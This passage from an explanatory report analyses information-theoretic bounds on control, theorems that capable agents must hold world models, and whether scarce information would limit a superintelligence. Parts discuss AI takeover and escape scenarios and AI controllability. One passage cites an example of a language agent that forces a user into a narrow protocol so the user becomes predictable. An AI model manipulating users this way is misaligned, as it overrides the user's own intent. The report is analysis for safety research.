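I(X;A) ≥ 1 − 0.0145 − 1.84 × √0.0145 ≈ 0.76 bits

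The least information that allows 99% success in this example is 0.92 bits, so the bound recovers most of it. The bound also does well on the password from the previous section. If the goal is just to get in, a blind agent's best loss is 50 bits, and an agent that always gets in must have all 50.

The baseline L₀ uses the actual starting distribution, a choice that made the inequality false when it was stated with entropy. The counterexample was the scrambling version of the game, in which two strings are equally likely and the agent sees which one came up. If the goal is 00000, a blind agent's best loss in that game is 1 bit and the sighted agent's loss is zero, so the theorem correctly certifies 1 bit of information. L₀ is also easier to find than B because it requires no search over starting distributions. The fellow gives a procedure that starts with a random choice of action and repeatedly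 adjusts the probabilities, and proves that it converges to the best blind policy as long as every outcome the goal calls for is achievable.

One drawback of this approach is that the observer has to know the goal, whereas the original theorem requires only entropies. Another is that KL divergence is an unusual measure of failure. Always taking the umbrella succeeds half the time, the same as deciding by coin toss, but its loss is infinite because it never succeeds in dry weather. Someone who cares about the success rate may not want to treat those two policies so differently.

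### Starting from success at many goals

Even this version covers one action and lets us infer only information about the starting state. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead start from an agent's success at many multi-step goals and infer that it has knowledge of the dynamics, which I(X;A) leaves out. Their theorem doesn't use the Touchette–Lloyd bound or measure anything in bits.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the rules never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and responds deterministically. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of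 success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable.

Then anyone who can query the agent with goals of their choice can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An experimenter can find out how often an agent expects pulling a lever to open a door by making the agent bet. The agent gets the goal "either press button L first, and then have the door open on at most k of the next 20 pulls, or press button R first, and then have it open on more than k". Its first move shows which outcome it considers more likely. If the true probability is 0.35, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7. By varying k and finding this switch, the experimenter can estimate the probability at about a third before anyone pulls the lever.

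For a transition with a probability of one half, an agent with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 reveals that probability to within 0.075. But if the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the permitted error is 0.0015, which is fifteen times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard while being badly wrong about unlikely transitions, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

The theorem assumes that the agent does well at every goal, which is a strong assumption. Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet it, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted model was still fairly accurate when the agent did well on average, and its average error shrank roughly as 1/√n.

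*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proved a version for average performance that also allows random choices. The basic step is to work out how often an agent chooses the worse of two complementary bets from how often it wins. If the better bet wins 75% of the time and the agent wins 10% less often than the best possible, it must choose the worse bet 15% of the time. The win rate is less informative when the bets have similar odds, because choosing the worse one lowers it only slightly.

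Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all have depth 1, meaning they concern only the very next state, even perfect performance places no limit on what the transition probabilities might be. This doesn't conflict with the Touchette–Lloyd bound, which also covers a single step, because that bound concerns what the agent knows about the current state, and an agent may need that knowledge without needing to know the transition probabilities.

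The original theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to them, and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for each bet always gets at least half the best possible score, and its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. After placing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. But it must know the odds when it bets. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent no longer has to know the underlying world.

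In all these results, the agent's goals determine how much its success reveals about its knowledge. Nayebi states explicitly that an agent can succeed without drawing distinctions that its goals never test. A system that succeeds at ordinary tasks hasn't necessarily been tested on anything like the bets in the proof. Richens and colleagues also caution that an agent may not plan with the model that can be recovered from its choices. On the other hand, an agent that knows a lot but plans badly will appear to know less than it does.

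Harwood and colleagues consider the goals in the proof unnatural and ask what follows from success at one ordinary goal. Their agent collects rewards that depend on the state, in an environment with n states and m actions, and follows the best deterministic policy. An observer who initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely gains exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment by learning which policy is optimal. This is because there are mⁿ possible policies and, by symmetry, each is optimal in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer gains about 46 bits, far too few to specify the transition probabilities precisely.

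The observer gains these bits by learning that the policy is optimal, but learns little from them about how the agent came to follow it. Learning that "Take action 1 in every state" is optimal provides as many bits as learning that any other policy is, yet a machine with its first button taped down would carry it out.

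## Judging whether lack of information would limit a superintelligence

The inference can also run the other way, from lack of information to lack of results. Applied to a superintelligence, the argument goes:

1. The task requires removing more entropy than any blind policy could, so H(X) − H(Y) is larger than B.
2. The AI doesn't already have the missing bits of information about X.
3. It can't observe them in the time available.
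4. Therefore it can't do the task.

The Touchette–Lloyd bound makes this argument valid but doesn't support its premises, whose truth depends on the task, the AI and the AI's access to the world.

### How much a strong reasoner has to see

In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a mind needs evidence to form accurate beliefs. If a mind has no mutual information with some part of its environment and later has 10 bits, it must have encountered evidence and processed at least some of it correctly. Otherwise it would have created mutual information out of nothing, which he says would violate the second law of thermodynamics. A mind that lacks information must therefore get it from evidence, but that evidence may still be easy to get.

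His *That Alien Message*, from the same year, argues that a strong reasoner needs very little information. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of about four million bits. People have a decade to think about each picture before the next one arrives. They work out that they are looking at a projection of a five-dimensional world, and by the third picture they have a good theory of its physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

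He accepts that finite data sets a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. But he thinks the limit is far above anything people achieve. A rough calculation (the author's own) shows why the raw number of bits isn't the obstacle. Suppose a law takes 1,000 bits to write down, and a reasoner gives it a starting probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A thousand perfectly chosen bits could then single it out, and one of the story's pictures has room for four thousand times as many.

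The computational physicist and pseudonymous blogger titotal objected in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the bits in a picture aren't perfectly chosen. The first few frames of a video rule out a great many possible worlds, but frame 21 adds little to the first 20. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on provides hardly any information.

The falling apple is poor evidence even for Newton's theory. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and don't visibly move toward each other. At half a meter apart, they attract each other with a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The acceleration titotal gives for this attraction is ten times too small, but that doesn't affect the argument. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to postulate an unseen object about 25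 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would be a simpler explanation. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

titotal argues against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. On titotal's reading, the AI would rate Newtonian gravity as very likely after three frames of the apple, and would think relativity fairly likely after one frame of the apple and one of a blade of grass. Yudkowsky only has the AI considering relativity, which takes mathematics and no observation of gravity at all. But an AI that wants to use a theory has to know whether to rely on it, and on that question titotal has the better argument. The two agree on the principle, since titotal's complaint is that the frames have almost no correlation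 with the quantities that would distinguish the theories. The story can't settle whether they do, because its author decided that the aliens' physics could be worked out from the pictures.

In addition to studying the pictures, the story's humans get internet access, read the aliens' physics papers and order materials from laboratories before they take over the aliens' world. titotal concedes that no real AI would be nearly as constrained as one that sees only a few frames.

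Neither of Yudkowsky's essays cites the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, nor does titotal's reply. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, lists it among results from control theory that he takes as evidence that people can't fully control advanced AI. Here the controllers are people and the system is the AI. The theorem only weakly supports this conclusion, because it limits what people can do with a given amount of information but doesn't show that they can't get enough. A blind action, such as cutting the power, may also have a large effect.

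### Whether the task needs information at all

Suppose an AI has to repair a disk holding about a million bits (2²⁰), exactly one of which has flipped. The AI knows what the disk should contain, so the only unknown is the location of the error, and H(X) = 20. If the AI can only flip bits, B = 0, and it needs all 20 bits of information about the location to be certain of repairing the disk. If it can overwrite the whole disk with a clean copy, it doesn't need to know where the error is.

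*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) makes a similar distinction for prediction. An agent can predict something perfectly either by identifying the hidden facts that determine it, or by overwriting it and predicting the value the agent has just imposed. In the second case, the agent may learn nothing about how things were before. In one of Csaky's examples, a language agent makes a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, without working out what the user intended.

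Destroying things often requires much less information than helping people, which usually requires knowing what they want and what their situation is. An agent that doesn't care what it overwrites has more blind policies (ones that don't depend on observations) to choose from, so scarce information may not prevent a catastrophe.

However, a large B doesn't prove that a blind agent would succeed. As with the password, B may reflect a start that the agent will never encounter. In that case, one has to work out directly how often a blind agent would succeed from the actual start.

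### What training has already supplied

I(X;A) includes information from any source, so an AI may know a lot about the present situation before it observes anything. Let D be its training data and O what it observes on the job. If its action depends on the state only through these two, the data-processing inequality gives

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;O|D)

The last term is what the observation adds to the training. Combining this with the theorem (the combination is the author's own), the AI's new observations must supply at least

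H(X) − H(Y) − B − I(X;D)

Suppose a server has one of 1,024 equally likely configurations, and an AI can succeed only by responding to the right one. With B = 0, it needs 10 bits. If its training data leave only eight configurations possible, it already has 7 of those bits, and three well-chosen yes-or-no tests will supply the rest. Using the full 10 bits would badly overestimate how much the AI still has to observe. Subtracting the training information from the 3 bits of uncertainty that remain after training would count that information twice and underestimate it.

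Training can teach a superintelligence a lot about how people choose passwords, which may be enough to guess a badly chosen one, but it can't reveal a password that someone generates at random afterwards.

### The present state and reusable laws

An AI may lack information about the current state of the world or about the laws that govern it. In the discussion of Wentworth's conjecture about observed bits, one commenter gave two examples of small amounts of knowledge with large effects: Maxwell's equations, which make electronics possible, and the choice of catalyst for the Haber process, which produces ammonia for fertilizer and explosives. dr s replied that both are knowledge of laws, and that running the Haber process also requires knowing that a particular tank contains the right ingredients. The more ammonia someone wants to make, the more of this second kind of knowledge they need.

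An example made up for this report shows the difference. Each of 1,000 lamps is on or off at random. Each lamp has two unlabeled buttons, arranged the same way on every lamp. One flips the lamp and the other does nothing. To be certain of turning all the lamps off, an agent needs 1,000 bits about which lamps are on and one bit about which button flips them. The agent can use the bit about the buttons on every lamp. If someone then resets the lamps at random, that bit will still be correct, but the other 1,000 will be out of date.

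If the agent sees the lamps but has to guess which button is which, half the time it will leave every lamp on. The result has only one bit of entropy, so by that measure the missing law hardly matters, even though leaving every lamp on is a complete failure. Entropy reduction alone therefore can't show how much an agent is limited by not knowing a law.

In this example the agent can learn the law by pressing one button and watching. Csaky proves that, in general, if an agent still has k bits of uncertainty about a hidden fact after its observations so far, any further observations that settle the matter must contain at least k bits that the agent couldn't already predict. This follows from basic properties of entropy and doesn't require the Touchette–Lloyd bound. Csaky adds that an agent may have to act before an informative experiment is possible, for example by getting a line of sight,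 touching an object or obtaining authorization. An agent that values only the information it will gain from its next action has no reason to take these steps.

This is the best argument that real-world feedback limits AI. More thought can help an agent choose an experiment, but it can't reveal the result if nothing the agent knows predicts it. The argument is strongest for new and poorly understood systems, and weak where people have already done the experiments and published the results.

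### From one step to many

The theorem covers a single action, while a superintelligence could observe, act and observe again. The following extension is the author's own derivation.

Let X₁ be the starting state, and let Xₜ₊₁ be the state after step t. At each step the agent makes an observation Oₜ and then acts. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and fresh chance. Let Rₜ be the record of all observations and actions before step t. The new information at that step is

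Iₜ = I(Xₜ;Oₜ|Rₜ)

which is what the observation adds to the record. Someone who has the record and the new observation is left with an uncertainty of H(Xₜ|Rₜ) − Iₜ about the current state. The agent's choice of action tells them nothing more about that state, because the agent had nothing else to go on. For any particular history, the action is then a fixed action applied to some distribution of states, so it removes at most B. Therefore

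H(Xₜ₊₁|Rₜ₊₁) ≥ H(Xₜ|Rₜ) − Iₜ − B

Adding this up over T steps, and using the fact that someone without the record is at least as uncertain about the final state, gives

H(X₁) − H(Xₜ₌T₊₁) ≤ T·B + I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T

where Xₜ₌T₊₁ is the state after the last step. The agent can remember everything and plan as cleverly as it likes.

For the disk with one flipped bit, B = 0 if the AI can only flip bits. If it gets one yes-or-no answer per step, removing the 20 bits of uncertainty takes at least 20 steps. Twenty steps are enough because each answer can halve the set of possible locations, and the AI can flip the faulty bit after the last answer.

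But 20 steps needn't take long. That depends on whether each step is a query to a computer or a year-long drug trial. The AI could also ask all its questions at once, by giving each location a 20-digit binary address and asking about every digit of the faulty bit's address, which would get it 20 bits in a single step. The AI would face a real delay only if its experiments were slow and it couldn't run them in parallel, perhaps because each depended on the result of the last.

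The term T·B also grows with time, so even if B is just one bit per step, the inequality allows a blind agent to remove 20 bits in 20 steps. An argument that relies on scarce information over a long period therefore works only if B is very close to zero or if there is a better estimate of what blind actions can achieve.

Touchette and Lloyd give their own version for continuous time, which also covers controllers with memory. They condition each term on the controller's past actions, so that only new information counts. Without this, the mutual information wouldn't shrink with the time step, and dividing by an ever smaller step would give an infinite rate. The rate at which a controller removes entropy is then at most the rate for blind control plus the rate at which the controller gathers new information, provided the limit exists as the time step goes to zero.

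### Keeping an unstable system steady

Touchette and Lloyd also simulated a chaotic system, where B is negative and a controller needs new information just to keep the entropy from rising. They used the logistic map, in which a number between 0 and 1 changes at each step by the rule

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

For the values of r they used, tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially on average. Each simulation had a target point where x would stay if it were exactly there, but drift away if it were slightly off. When x came close to the target, the controller measured it and adjusted r slightly to push it back. In one run, they turned the controller on at step 50. When they turned it off at step 150, the instability returned at once.

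They then calculated the entropy from about 10,000 controlled trajectories for each of four target points. The last column here converts their growth rates to bits:

| r | Target point | Bits needed per step to hold steady |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5950 | 0.7218 | 0.25 |
| 3.6825 | 0.7284 | 0.50 |
| 3.7825 | 0.7356 | 0.59 |
| 3.9290 | 0.7455 | 0.79 |

At r = 3.7825, the uncertainty about x grows by about 0.59 bits per step, so the spread of x grows by a factor of about 1.5. If the sensor reports only an interval containing x, the theorem predicts that the controller can't keep x within an interval less than 1.5 times as wide. The simulated controllers came close to this limit without beating it, but did clearly worse than the limit when the sensor added bell-curve noise instead. The prediction is approximate because Touchette and Lloyd used the average rate of spreading and ignored the small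 changes in r.

This shows why training can't replace observation in an unstable system. At this rate, ten extra bits of precision about the starting point would last only about 17 steps, and predicting each further step would require another 0.59 bits. That is very little information, so an AI with a working camera would have enough unless the system had a huge number of independent unstable parts or the camera didn't capture the ones that mattered. Cutting off the AI's observations would hinder it more than limiting their resolution.

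### The limit on what comes out

An AI also has to affect the world through its outputs. Wentworth proved that the number of bits of optimization can't increase with distance from the optimizer. He again uses KL divergence from a reference distribution, so this result is separate from the Touchette–Lloyd bound.

Let M₀ be the optimizer's output, M₁ the part of the world it affects directly, M₂ the part that M₁ affects, and so on. Let Dᵢ be the KL divergence at layer i. Each layer responds to the previous one by the same rule whether or not the optimizer is present, so layer i+1 adds no difference of its own, and the joint divergence for layers i and i+1 is Dᵢ. This joint divergence also equals Dᵢ₊₁ plus a remainder that can't be negative, so Dᵢ₊₁ ≤ Dᵢ.

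One reader tested his understanding with a video game example. A player has an hour to make something absurd happen, such as every character falling over dead at once, and can enter 10,000 binary inputs per second, or 36 million bits in total. If the player can make the event certain, its probability under random inputs must be at least 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Another reader objected that a game receives no inputs, rather than random ones, when the player walks away. If "no input" is the reference, the divergence for any other sequence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. Wentworth agreed that his work didn't settle where the reference distribution should come from. A reader also pointed out that the result is a textbook version of the second law, and asked whether it still applies when an optimizer changes how other agents work. It does if the layers include those agents' inner workings, but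 an analyst who treats the agents as fixed machinery will get the wrong answer.

Csaky has a related result for an AI that interacts with the world only through an interface carrying at most b bits in total. The influence of its observations on its actions and the influence of its actions on its later observations can't together exceed b bits. An AI that uses most of a narrow channel to exert influence has little capacity left for learning.

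Neither result implies that a narrow channel is safe. A reader of Wentworth's proof imagined someone sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then remakes the world. If the code is 8,000 bits long, random output would match it and start the same superintelligence with probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, so by Wentworth's measure the sender has performed at most 8,000 bits of optimization, however much the world changes. Wentworth replied that the sender couldn't also choose a specific goal for the new AI without sending more bits. The number of bits sent limits how precisely the sender can choose among outcomes, but even the least precise choice may be disastrous.
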